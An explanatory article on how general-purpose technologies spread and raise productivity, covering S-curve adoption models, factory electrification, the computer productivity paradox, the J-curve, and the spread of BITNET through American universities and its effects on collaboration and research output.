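# How Fast General-Purpose Technologies Spread in Academic Research

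## What is a general-purpose technology, and how is its spread measured?

A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. The usual examples are steam power, electricity, the internal combustion engine and information technology. Electricity and computers each took decades to raise measured productivity, and economists disagree about whether artificial intelligence will take as long. This question is hard to answer by studying universities, because the knowledge their researchers produce is not sold by the unit, and "adoption" can mean anything from buying a licence to changing how a whole field works.

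### The three marks

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in the 1990s. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) restates it as three characteristics.

- **Wide use.** The technology spreads to most sectors. Electricity did: all fifteen American manufacturing sectors that Jovanovic and Rousseau tracked, from printing to rubber, took it up at roughly the same time.
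- **Continuing improvement.** The technology gets better and so keeps lowering its users' costs. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, compare a $349 graphics chip of 2007 with a $299 chip of 2024 that computes about fifty times as fast.
- **Further invention.** The technology makes it easier for its users to invent products and processes of their own. The microprocessor, which Intel introduced in 1971, became the key component of the personal computer.

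Jovanovic and Rousseau point out that most technologies have each of these marks to some degree, so there is room for argument about borderline cases. They also note that further invention partly overlaps with wide use, because it means the technology has reached the sector that does the inventing, which includes universities. A general-purpose technology can also be an "invention in the method of invention", the term economists use for anything that makes research itself more efficient, as the microscope did.

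Economists usually place AI in this class because it has all three marks to some degree. Most of the recent evidence concerns generative AI, the branch that produces text, images or code. Its best-known products are built on language models, AI systems trained on text that can write, summarise, code and reason. Use is already broad but uneven. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of American occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% of occupations do at least half use it. On improvement, Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. They count coding assistants and new control systems for robots among the further inventions AI has led to. They call the evidence "suggestive" and leave open whether organisations will change enough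 to get the full benefit.

### The S-curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use, including the changes in habits and institutions that make it useful. Since that is a lot to measure, most studies begin with only the share of potential users who have adopted the technology, plotted against time. The curve is usually S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening.

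The classic study is about seed. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the use of hybrid seed corn in each American state and crop-reporting district. The logistic curve has three parameters:

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − m)))

Here t is time, usually in years. K is the ceiling, the share of potential users who eventually adopt. It can be below 100%, since some farmers have land that does not suit the new seed. The midpoint m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. The speed b sets how steep the curve is.

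The value of b determines how long the main phase of adoption takes, from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Adoption reaches 10% of the ceiling when exp(−b(t − m)) equals 9, at t = m − ln(9)/b, and 90% when the same term equals 1/9, at t = m + ln(9)/b. The gap between the two dates is 2 ln(9)/b, or about 4.4/b, so the main phase takes about 4.4 years when b = 1 and 44 years when b = 0.1.

Griliches (1960) later argued that the S-shape was neither new nor very surprising, but that it was useful for summarizing a mass of data in three numbers. Researchers could then ask why some areas started earlier, moved faster or stopped higher than others. Instead of the midpoint, he used an "origin", which Stokey (2018) describes as the date of 10% penetration, or m − 2.2/b when penetration is measured against the ceiling. Jovanovic and Rousseau instead begin an era when the technology reaches 1% diffusion in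 the median sector. This puts the start of electrification in 1894, twelve years after Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's first availability and its use by a stated share of potential users, so a lag reported without that share means little.

The oldest explanation for the S-shape is that information about a new technology spreads from adopters to non-adopters, much as an infection does. Adoption grows slowly at first because there are few adopters to learn from, and slowly at the end because few people are left to persuade. The logistic curve captures this pattern, since its growth at any moment is b × share × (1 − share/K). Other explanations produce a similar shape. Potential users may differ in what they would gain or pay, so they adopt at different times as the technology gets cheaper. Or they may wait while a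 few pioneers experiment, then copy them in a rush. A good fit to the data does not show which of these processes produced the curve.

Under this formula, adoption grows almost exponentially while it is far below the ceiling. Doubling K and moving m later by about 0.7/b years leaves this early part of the curve nearly unchanged. Early data can therefore give a fair estimate of the speed of adoption but almost no indication of where it will stop.

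The traditional measure also ignores how much each adopter uses a technology. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, observe that it counts a company as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. They prefer measures that include intensity of use, meaning how often, for how long and for which tasks an adopter uses a technology. For instance, card transactions per person equal the fraction of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per holder, and the traditional measure captures only the fraction. When the measure includes intensity, the spread of a technology often doesn't follow an S-curve. The logistic curve fitted poorly in 2,084 of the 3,921 combinations of technology and country that they report, or 53%. In about half of these cases the ceiling kept rising, as it did for cars and personal computers. This is likely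 when a technology keeps improving, because each improvement creates new uses.

### Four clocks

Much confusion about speed comes from comparing the dates of different events. The time a technology takes to spread can be measured from when the invention first works to any of four later points: first availability, when a given group of people can obtain it; first use; intensive use; and a measurable rise in productivity.

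Arrival and intensity of use are worth measuring separately because they have historically followed different patterns. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimated each for 25 major technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after its invention. The paper calls this the adoption lag, but it measures arrival in a country, not spread among its people. Over time, poor countries narrowed the gap with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived, while the gap in how intensively people used them widened.

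The same separation between availability and use can occur within a single department. Suppose a university buys a licence in year 0 for a language model that can transcribe and classify handwritten parish registers, and all forty researchers in its history department can log in from the first morning. This is deployment, which means making a capability available to users whether or not they use it. The time to availability is measured up to this point.

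First use takes longer. Suppose ten of the forty historians work on periods or questions that the registers can't help with, so the ceiling is thirty people. If b is 1.1 and the midpoint falls at two and a half years, three historians have tried the model after six months, fifteen after two and a half years and twenty-seven after four and a half.

Of the fifteen who have tried it by the midpoint, twelve ran a few pages through it and went back to their old methods. Three use it every day on whole archives. A survey of the department would correctly put adoption at 37.5% if it counted everyone who had ever used the technology, and at 7.5% if it counted only daily users.

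For the rest to catch up with those three, the department has to scan its registers, measure how often the model misreads names, agree on how to check its output and teach all this to doctoral students. Economists call such work complementary investment, meaning the reorganisation, training, data and equipment needed before a new technology raises productivity. The work fills much of years three and four, and the department publishes slightly fewer articles than before because scans and checking procedures do not count as publications. In year seven it publishes fifty articles with the staff and hours that used to produce forty. The productivity lag, the time between first availability and the first measurable rise in output per unit of input, is therefore seven years, although half of the eventual users had tried the model within two and a half.

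The dip followed by a rise is a small productivity J-curve. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes the same problem in national accounts, where statisticians mismeasure or miss much complementary investment. Official figures then understate productivity growth in a technology's early years and overstate it later, when the investment pays off.

Recent American figures for AI differ in the same way as the invented department's figures. The table combines surveys that Baily and colleagues collect with a quarterly survey of workers that the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* summarises.

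| What the survey measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI, Census Bureau sample, March 2026 | 17% | Baily and colleagues |
| Firms using AI, McKinsey survey, November 2025 | 88% | Baily and colleagues |
| Workers who had used AI at work, late 2025 | 50% | Baily and colleagues |
| Workers using AI daily, late 2025 | 13% | Baily and colleagues |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week, spring 2026 | 39.2% | FRED Blog |
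| Work hours in which generative AI assisted, spring 2026 | 6.3% | FRED Blog |
| Work hours saved, spring 2026 | 2.2% | FRED Blog |

The two figures for firms differ widely, mainly because the Census Bureau samples businesses of every size, nearly all of them small, while McKinsey's list is mostly large corporations. The figures for workers differ because the surveys asked different questions. A time saving of 2.2% is about 53 minutes in a forty-hour week. This figure is based on workers' own estimates, and an hour saved adds to output only if the worker uses it productively.

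### How a university differs from a firm

Statisticians can measure a firm's productivity by dividing the value of what it sells by the hours its staff work, using prices to weigh one product against another. Research results have no price that reflects their value. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, explains why a market would price them poorly. A buyer needs to know something about a finding before paying for it, and that knowledge already provides part of the benefit. Many others will benefit later without paying at all. Competitive markets would therefore seriously undervalue research, which is why governments and foundations fund so much of it.

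In universities, the judgement of other researchers has to take the place of price. Academics typically receive a salary, often tied to teaching, while their reputation, promotion, grants and prizes depend on what their peers make of their published results. The credit goes to whoever reaches a result first. David contrasts this with mining, where a second ton of coal earns the miner about as much as the first. A paper that repeats an earlier one earns its author very little, even though the repetition may help to show that the result is sound. A tool that helps researchers finish sooner is therefore attractive to each of them, even when it only changes who finishes first.

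Researchers have to disclose what they found and how they found it to claim priority, so they have reason to publish a better method that a company would have reason to keep secret. Anyone willing to learn the published method can then use it without paying, so new methods should become available faster in universities than in industry. But the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Could AI slow science?* that there are few incentives to correct flawed scientific results, whereas a software company loses customers if it leaves bugs in its product. Scientific errors can therefore persist for years.

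Without prices, universities and funders tend to rely on what they can count, such as papers and grant money. These counts conflate production, the volume of papers and other output, with progress, the growth of reliable and important knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the two and argue that progress has lagged behind production. One of their examples is plate tectonics. Before geologists accepted that continents move, they tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and no number of further papers in that tradition would have amounted to the same advance.

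Production is easy to measure, but progress has no objective metric, so researchers rely on indirect signs such as citation patterns, the age of the discoveries that win Nobel Prizes, and scientists' opinions of past breakthroughs. Each can mislead. For example, one well-known citation measure, designed to identify work that breaks with earlier research, does not rate the AlphaFold paper as disruptive, although AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures are among the most celebrated results in recent biology. Similarly, the invented history department's ten extra articles a year can be counted as soon as journals publish them, but other historians may need a decade to find out whether the articles change what is known about parish life and whether the transcriptions they rely on are accurate.

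## Why did electricity and computers take decades to raise productivity?

A factory sells what it makes, so economists can date a new technology's effect on factories much more precisely than its effect on universities. The case they know best is the electrification of American manufacturing. Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David traced the delay mainly to the factories, which their owners had built around steam engines, while electricity was most useful in buildings designed for it.

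### From one engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single steam engine or water wheel powered every machine in a typical factory of 1880. The engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, which drove the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Belts also ran between floors through holes that could let a fire spread. The shafts and belts all turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

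Electric motors first drove factory machinery in 1883. Early adopters usually put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Motors were cleaner and ran more steadily than steam engines, which mattered in printing and textiles, but they did not change how the work was organised.

In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Managers could stop one group of machines while the others ran, and a factory with group drive typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel for power made up about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving on fuel lowered total costs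 by less than 1%.

The last step was unit drive, with a separate motor for each machine. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it except for the largest machines, because it often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as sharing a motor among a group of machines. The machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so a shared motor had to meet only their average demand, while each separate motor had to meet its own machine's peak.

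The freedom to rearrange the factory justified the expense. With no shafts overhead, manufacturers could place machines in the order of the work and run cranes anywhere in the plant. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that factories could spread over a single storey, with lighter walls, and that managers could alter one department without shutting down the rest. In 1901 the Columbia professor F. B. Crocker told fellow engineers that manufacturers often got 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. His figures came from owners who had chosen to electrify and were pleased with the result, so they may overstate the typical gain. Still, engineers understood the advantage about two decades before most factories had it.

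### Forty years to reach half of factory power

Electricity took roughly forty years to reach half of factory power in the United States. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) dates the first central power stations to 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors made up well under 0.5% of the mechanical power capacity of American manufacturing. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. Devine puts it at 25% in 1909, and David and Wright put it at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

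David's main explanation is that the old plants still worked. An owner who had already paid for a steam-powered mill had to weigh the full cost of a new building against only the savings in running costs. For many owners the new building wasn't worth it until the old one wore out or demand outgrew it.

Electricity also got cheaper only slowly at first. By David's figures, its real price fell by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the following decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Politics contributed to the faster decline, because utilities largely escaped regulation by individual towns, which helped them raise money for large power stations and regional networks.

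A third reason was a shortage of people who knew how to build the new kind of factory. According to a 1990 article by David, quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), engineers had to work out the details of unit drive for many kinds of plant in many places, and only this experience produced enough architects and electrical engineers who could do it well.

Even without these obstacles, the largest productivity gains would have come late. Suppose that switching to electricity cuts a factory's costs by a fraction g, and that factories that have switched produce a share s of all output. If costs were 1 per unit before, the average cost is now 1 − gs, and output per unit of cost grows at the rate

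g × (ds/dt) / (1 − gs)

If s follows a logistic curve that ends at 100%, ds/dt is largest when s is one half. The denominator keeps shrinking, so productivity growth peaks slightly later, at about 54% adoption when g is 0.3. David makes the general point that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth after it passes 50% adoption. Early on, adoption can double every few years and still add very little to productivity, because so few factories use the technology.

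### The surge of the 1920s

The timing in American manufacturing fits this arithmetic well. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to the combined input of labour and capital) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause was probably something most factories had in common.

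The figures for capital are better evidence that electricity was part of that cause. Unit drive eliminated heavy shafts and belts and made the remaining equipment more productive, so it should have raised output per unit of capital. In the index Devine reproduces, output per unit of capital fell by about half between 1879 and 1919 and then rose 52% in ten years. David and Wright also found that it rose more in industries that had electrified further.

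But other changes also affected most factories. More than a million Europeans a year had emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this migration and new laws then ended it. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective and workers changed jobs less often. Businesses were also investing heavily in new plants, and Ford's moving assembly line was spreading. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to both the new factories and the new labour market, which they think reinforced each other. For example, a breakdown did more damage in a fast-flowing electrified plant, which gave its owner a reason to pay for reliable, experienced workers.

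Researchers cannot separate these causes using national totals, and they had little other data because the manuscript records of the Census of Manufacturing no longer exist. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* instead uses state reports on individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Manufacturers that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not. This supports the view that electricity itself made a difference, since the end of immigration and the good investment climate affected both groups, but it does not show how much of the national surge was due to electricity.

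### Solow's remark

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the productivity paradox, or the Solow paradox. In *Computer and Dynamo* (1989), David replied that people in 1900 could have said the same about electric dynamos.

David reports that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966 but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, although businesses were buying computers in large numbers. Its growth picked up from about 1997, and by 2005 Jovanovic and Rousseau judged that the effect of computers was finally visible in the productivity figures.

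One explanation for the slow decades was that productivity had grown but statisticians had missed it. They calculate real output by dividing the value of sales by a price index, so an index that overstates inflation makes growth look too low. A government commission under the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the consumer price index overstated the annual rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points. David tested whether an error of this size could explain the slowdown by adding up to 1.1 points a year to productivity growth after 1966 and nothing before. This assumption favours the explanation far more than is plausible. Even so, growth after 1966 was at most 1.14% a year, compared with 1.4% earlier.

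Measurement error can explain a slowdown only if the error grew. David therefore also looked at the economy's shift towards services, construction and other sectors whose output is hard to measure, but this accounted for only about 12% of the slowdown in output per hour. He thought new products were a more promising explanation. Statisticians add them to price indexes only after their prices have fallen steeply. New products' share of the goods in American supermarkets also rose, by a rough estimate, from 9% in 1975 to 46% in 1992. Mismeasurement probably explains some of the paradox, but no one had shown that it explains most of it.

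Another explanation was that computers were still too small a part of the economy. A type of equipment directly contributes to growth by roughly its share of national income multiplied by its own growth rate. David cites estimates by Daniel Sichel for 1987 to 1993, in which computer hardware accounted for about 0.9% of income and grew by 17% a year, while software accounted for 0.7% and grew by 15%. Together they added about 0.26 percentage points to annual growth. This explains why computers did not raise growth by much, but not why growth had fallen so far.

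David himself thought productivity lagged because offices, like factories before them, had not yet reorganised. Many firms had added personal computers to their mainframes and used them largely as terminals, so they paid for two systems, much as factories using early group drive had added electric motors but kept their shafts. Personal computers had also replaced machines built for a single task, such as dedicated word processors, and took more work to adapt to each job. Even a business letter now involved style sheets, file servers, backups and someone to repair the equipment. David suggested that such chores sometimes used up the time the computer saved, though he did not think this was the average experience. He expected larger gains once networks led firms to redesign how work moved between people.

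### The two eras compared

Jovanovic and Rousseau compared electricity and computers using fifteen more years of data than David had when he first drew the parallel. They started each era when the technology reached 1% diffusion.

| | Electricity | Information technology |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the era | 1894 | 1971 |
| Adoption by firms | Levelled off around 1929 | Still rising in the early 2000s |
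| Differences between sectors | Small: most adopted at about the same time | Large: some sectors lagged by ten years or more |
| Fall in price relative to consumer prices | About tenfold, 1903–2000 | About ten-thousandfold, 1960–1999 |
| Productivity growth early in the era | Slower than before | Slower than before, and by a larger margin |

Computer prices fell much faster than electricity prices, yet computers spread more slowly among firms and did not raise productivity much sooner. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that the rapid fall in prices may itself have given firms a reason to wait, since next year's computer would be much better value. For households, they think the main barrier was the effort of learning to use the machine. Cheaper hardware does not remove either problem, and a faster fall in price gives firms more reason to wait.

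They conclude that the two eras are strikingly similar and that in each a new general-purpose technology first slowed growth and later raised it. The evidence for the initial slowdown is weaker for computers. Productivity growth had started to decline more than a decade before the microprocessor appeared in 1971, so the microprocessor cannot have started the decline, although adapting to it may have prolonged the decline. The comparison of how fast the two technologies spread is also rough, because electricity is measured as a share of factory horsepower and computers as a share of the whole capital stock.

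### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute their productivity J-curve to uncounted complementary investment, which could explain part of the early slowdown in both the electricity and computer eras. An example with invented numbers shows how this investment distorts productivity figures from year to year.

Suppose an insurance office with 100 employees, who each settle 1,000 claims a year, buys a new computer system. For two years, ten employees redesign forms, clean up records and train their colleagues instead of settling claims, and in the third year five of them finish the job. From that year on, the new system lets each employee settle 1,200 claims. The last three columns of the table are in thousands of claims. The value of the reorganisation is the number of claims the staff involved could have settled instead.

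| Year | Staff settling claims | Staff reorganising | Recorded output | Value of reorganisation | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Recorded output per employee falls by 10% in year 1, although everyone is working as hard and as well as before. In year 3 it rises by 27%, while full output rises by 20%. In year 4 the recorded figure rises by another 5%, but only because the last five people have gone back to settling claims.

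The official figures overstate later productivity growth for another reason. The redesigned office is a form of capital, since it took 25 person-years to create and will be useful for years. If accountants had recorded it, they would credit part of the 20,000 extra claims a year to that investment, as they would with a new building. Because they did not, all of the extra output counts as a rise in total factor productivity.

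Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a model of this kind to correct the American figures for unrecorded investment related to computers and research. In a 2018 working paper, they estimated that total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. By these estimates, productivity grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than the official figures show over those thirteen years. The correction was large for software and smaller for hardware. The estimates depend on the value researchers assign to unrecorded work, so the direction of the correction is more certain than its size.

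The J-curve explains a delay in the statistics but only part of the delay in real gains. In the insurance office, perfect accounts would remove the dip in years 1 and 2, but policyholders would still wait until year 3 for faster service. The theory is also hard to test while a technology is new, because an office whose reorganisation will succeed has the same poor figures in year 2 as one whose reorganisation will fail. David warned that firms in such a transition put some of their resources into approaches that fail, and that a later rise in productivity is not guaranteed.

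### Are the lags getting shorter?

Adoption lags have probably shortened, at least for consumer goods. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fits trend lines to the spread of electricity, telephones, microwave ovens and other technologies among American households. The fitted time to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 years in 2000. The time to reach 10% did not fall, so the speedup came after that point.

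The sample is small, and the way Epoch AI chose it probably exaggerates the trend. It includes only technologies that had reached 70% of households in data ending in 2005. A slow technology from 1900 had a century to qualify, whereas one from 1985 could qualify only if it spread within twenty years. The internet was too recent to be included. Epoch AI acknowledges a selection bias but does not think it changes the conclusion much.

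Across countries the trend is mixed. Comin and Mestieri found that gaps in when technologies arrive have narrowed, but gaps in how intensively they are used have widened. Jovanovic and Rousseau also found that American households took up personal computers at about the same pace as they had taken up electricity some eighty years earlier, and that firms took up computers more slowly. A trend based mainly on household appliances may therefore not hold for general-purpose technologies, because a microwave oven is useful on the day it arrives, while a computer requires its owner to learn new skills.

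Epoch AI extends its trend to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and gets about 8 years for a technology to reach 10% of households and 13 years to reach 70%. By its estimate, 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly in just under two years, and 30% about six months after that. The ChatGPT figures count people rather than households, but the difference in speed is too large for that to matter much.

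Households can adopt a product quickly without anyone reorganising a workplace, so faster adoption does not necessarily mean a shorter productivity lag. Whether the lag has shortened depends on the starting date chosen for each technology. If the productivity surges from electricity and computers began in 1919 and 1997, the lag fell from 38 years to 26, measured from the first central power stations in 1881 and the microprocessor in 1971. With Jovanovic and Rousseau's starting dates of 1894 and 1971, it stayed almost the same, at 25 and 26 years. If the computer era began with the mainframes of the early 1950s, the lag grew to about 45 years.

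Two cases cannot settle which of these is right, and they are not independent tests of the theory, since David developed his account of electricity partly to explain what was happening with computers. He found some close numerical matches between the two. For example, the share of factory power from motors that drove individual machines or groups of them grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and computers' share of the services of business equipment grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. But he thought such matches were more likely to be coincidences than signs of a common mechanism. In his view, the history of the dynamo showed that it was too early in 1990 to be disappointed with computers. It did not show that productivity had to surge, or when it would. The same limit applies to forecasters who now use this history to predict the pace of AI.

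## How quickly did universities take up computer networks, and did research output rise?

American research universities took up computer networks in less than a decade, far faster than factories had taken up electricity. It is harder to tell whether they produced more research as a result. The best evidence comes from BITNET, an early network that carried email, files and mailing lists between campuses. The City University of New York and Yale opened its first link in May 1981. Unlike older networks such as the Defense Department's ARPANET, BITNET was open to scholars in every field. Its records also give the date each campus joined, so economists can compare researchers at universities that joined early with those at universities that joined later.

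### From three universities to 225

Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, tracked BITNET connections at 270 American universities whose researchers published in leading electrical engineering journals. Three had joined by 1981, 66 by 1984, 183 by 1987 and 225 by 1990. At that pace, half of the 270 had joined by about the end of 1985, less than five years after the first link, compared with roughly forty years for electricity in factories. This comparison exaggerates how much faster BITNET spread, because a university counted as a member from its first link, whereas the factory figures measure the share of power that was electric.

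Joining was also much easier than rebuilding a factory. According to *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022), a new member had to lease a telephone line to an existing one, let a later member connect through its computers, and contribute some storage and processing power. Membership was free until 1986, but leasing a long line could be expensive. The founders, Ira Fuchs and Greydon Freeman, wrote to and telephoned the heads of university computing centres, who decided whether to join.

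The counts rise in a rough S-shape, but the logistic curve does not fit them well. If n is the number of members and K is the ceiling, also as a number of universities, the logistic formula can take this form:

1/n(t) = 1/K + c × exp(−bt)

Here c is a constant. The reciprocal of the count, 1/n, falls towards 1/K, and each fall should be the same fraction of the one before over equal intervals. It fell by 0.318 between 1981 and 1984, 0.0097 in the next three years and 0.0010 in the three after that. The second fall was 3% of the first, but the third was 11% of the second. The speed b is therefore about 1.16 when calculated from the first three counts and about 0.75 when calculated from the last three.

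| Year | Universities connected | Share of the 270 | Curve through the first three counts | Curve through the last three counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 3 | 1% | 3 | 9 |
| 1984 | 66 | 24% | 66 | 66 |
| 1987 | 183 | 68% | 183 | 183 |
| 1990 | 225 | 83% | 193 | 225 |

Fitting the curve in 1987 would have predicted that BITNET would level off at about 194 of these universities, but it passed that number within three years. The broader count that Wernsdorf and colleagues use also outgrew its forecast. They count 36 American universities in 1983, 133 in 1985 and 248 in 1987. Those figures imply a ceiling of about 302, but 365 had joined by 1990.

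Adoption probably had a steep start and a long tail because different kinds of university joined on different schedules, so the overall curve combined a fast S-curve with several slow ones. Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, tracked 430 institutions and found that nearly all of the top 25 joined BITNET within five years, while only about half of those outside the top 50 had joined by 1990.

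*The Diffusion of IT in Higher Education* (Winkler, Levin and Stephan, 2009) covers a much wider group of 1,348 colleges, universities and medical schools. By October 1990, 31% of the whole group had joined BITNET. The share was 81% among research and medical institutions, 25% among master's-level institutions and 13% among liberal arts colleges. So BITNET had reached either 83% or 31% of American higher education that year, depending on which institutions count as potential users.

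BITNET adoption never levelled off on its own, because the internet overtook the network in the early 1990s and it closed in 1996. Universities' adoption of the internet can be tracked through their domain names (usually ending in ".edu"), which they began to register in 1985. Nearly all of the top 25 universities registered one within two years, but only about 60% of those outside the top 50 had one by 1993. The last of the 1,348 institutions registered in 2006, 21 years after the first.

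### Collaboration

Kellerman (1986), in *The diffusion of BITNET*, described the network's spread as extremely fast and thought such systems could dramatically change scientists' work. Economists have since found the clearest change in who worked with whom.

Agrawal and Goldfarb took all 36,315 possible pairs of their 270 universities and recorded, for each year from 1981 to 1991, whether researchers from the two universities had published a paper together in any of seven electrical engineering journals. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in collaboration after both universities joined BITNET with the change over the same years in pairs where at least one had not. This removes the effects of permanent differences between pairs and of trends that affected all pairs.

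Collaboration rose by about 40% once both universities had joined. The starting level was very low, so this amounts to roughly seven extra collaborating pairs a year in every 10,000. When only one of the two had joined, collaboration did not change, as one would expect if the network itself was responsible. Collaboration also did not rise in the years before the connection, which makes it less likely that ambitious universities were buying network links and seeking partners at the same time. But universities chose when to join, so some explanations of this kind remain possible.

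The gains went mainly to middle-tier universities. Agrawal and Goldfarb divided the 270 universities into three equal groups by the grants they had received from the National Science Foundation. Collaboration between top and middle universities rose by 133%, while pairs of top universities showed no detectable increase. This may be because rich departments ran the expensive experiments and sent the data to colleagues elsewhere for analysis. The effect on these top-middle pairs was several times larger when the campuses were less than 100 kilometres apart, like the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area. This suggests that email helped most when collaborators could also meet.

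*Tools or Toys?* (Hamermesh and Oster, 2002) compared articles in three major economics journals from 1970–79 and 1992–96. The 1998 working paper of the same title counted coauthors as distant if they had spent less than nine months within fifty miles of each other in the four years before publication. The share of coauthored work that was distant rose from about 5% to about 20%, though more collaboration does not necessarily mean better research.

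Hamermesh and Oster found that distant coauthors' papers received fewer citations than those of coauthors who lived near each other, even after adjusting for the authors' earlier citations, the journal and the length of the article. The gap did not narrow between the two periods. They had expected distant coauthors to write the better papers, since working at a distance took extra effort and would be worthwhile only with an unusually good partner. They had also expected this advantage to shrink as communication got cheaper.

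They attribute this to economists using the new technology partly for pleasure. Many distant coauthors said they had been friends in graduate school. They estimate that an economist who chose a distant coauthor gave up 1.76 citations over four years, which would cost at least $640 in salary.

The study is weaker evidence about networks than the BITNET studies, because it compares two periods without data on when anyone got email, and fax machines and cheaper telephone calls arrived in the same years. Even with fewer citations per paper, the total amount of useful research could have risen if some of the papers by distant coauthors would otherwise not have been written.

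### Output

Agrawal and Goldfarb could not say whether BITNET made universities more productive overall. They had no data on hours or other inputs, and the seven journals they studied published a fairly constant number of papers, so an extra paper from one university largely displaced a paper from another. Middle-ranked universities published slightly more in these journals after joining BITNET, but the increase was only weakly statistically significant.

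A 2009 working paper by Ding and colleagues came closer to answering the question by following individual scientists, using a random sample of 3,771 American life scientists between 1969 and 1993. A BITNET connection in the previous year was associated with about 3.5% more papers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% fewer to 10% more, so the result was not statistically significant. Domain names also had no significant average effect.

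The gains varied by gender, career stage and university rank. Women published 13% more after their university joined BITNET, while men's output barely changed. Scientists who had received their doctorates 9 to 14 years earlier published about 16% more. Output rose 17% at universities ranked 26 to 50 and 6% at those outside the top 50, but did not rise at the top 25.

The figures for career stage and university rank are less reliable than the figure for women. The regression for women controls for the usual difference in output between the sexes, but the other regressions don't control for the usual differences between career stages or between university ranks. Mid-career scientists published more than beginners anyway, so part of their 16% may have nothing to do with the network.

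The journal version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2010), uses a smaller sample of 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions. It reports that BITNET raised output on average, and that women and scientists outside elite institutions gained most. The other version also reports gains for these two groups, but not the average gain.

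Winkler and colleagues, who also worked on both of these papers, got weaker results from a national survey of people with doctorates. In the 1995 survey, life scientists whose institutions had registered a domain name by early 1989 reported about 60% more articles over five years than those whose institutions had not. After the analysis adjusted for each institution's research intensity, the difference fell to about 7% and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the apparent benefit arose because strong research universities adopted first. Women gained no more than men. However, the surveys contain no publication counts for the middle and late 1980s, when BITNET was spreading fastest, so they are a poor test of BITNET's effect.

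Patents rose more clearly than papers. Wernsdorf and colleagues compared patenting near universities that had just joined BITNET with patenting near those that would join later. The two groups followed similar trends until the first group connected. Afterwards, universities that had joined gained an extra 0.3 patents a year per 100,000 local residents, about 34% of their average in those years. This percentage is inflated because many universities had few or no patents. The increase is about 11% in a statistical model better suited to such data.

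Almost all of the extra patents drew on scientific articles, either directly or through an earlier patent. Most came from teams with at least one new member, which fits the evidence on collaboration. The increase was concentrated in less densely populated areas, where researchers probably had fewer potential partners nearby. But the average patent received about 13% fewer citations than before, so the number of useful inventions rose less than the number of patents.

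### Connection and personal use

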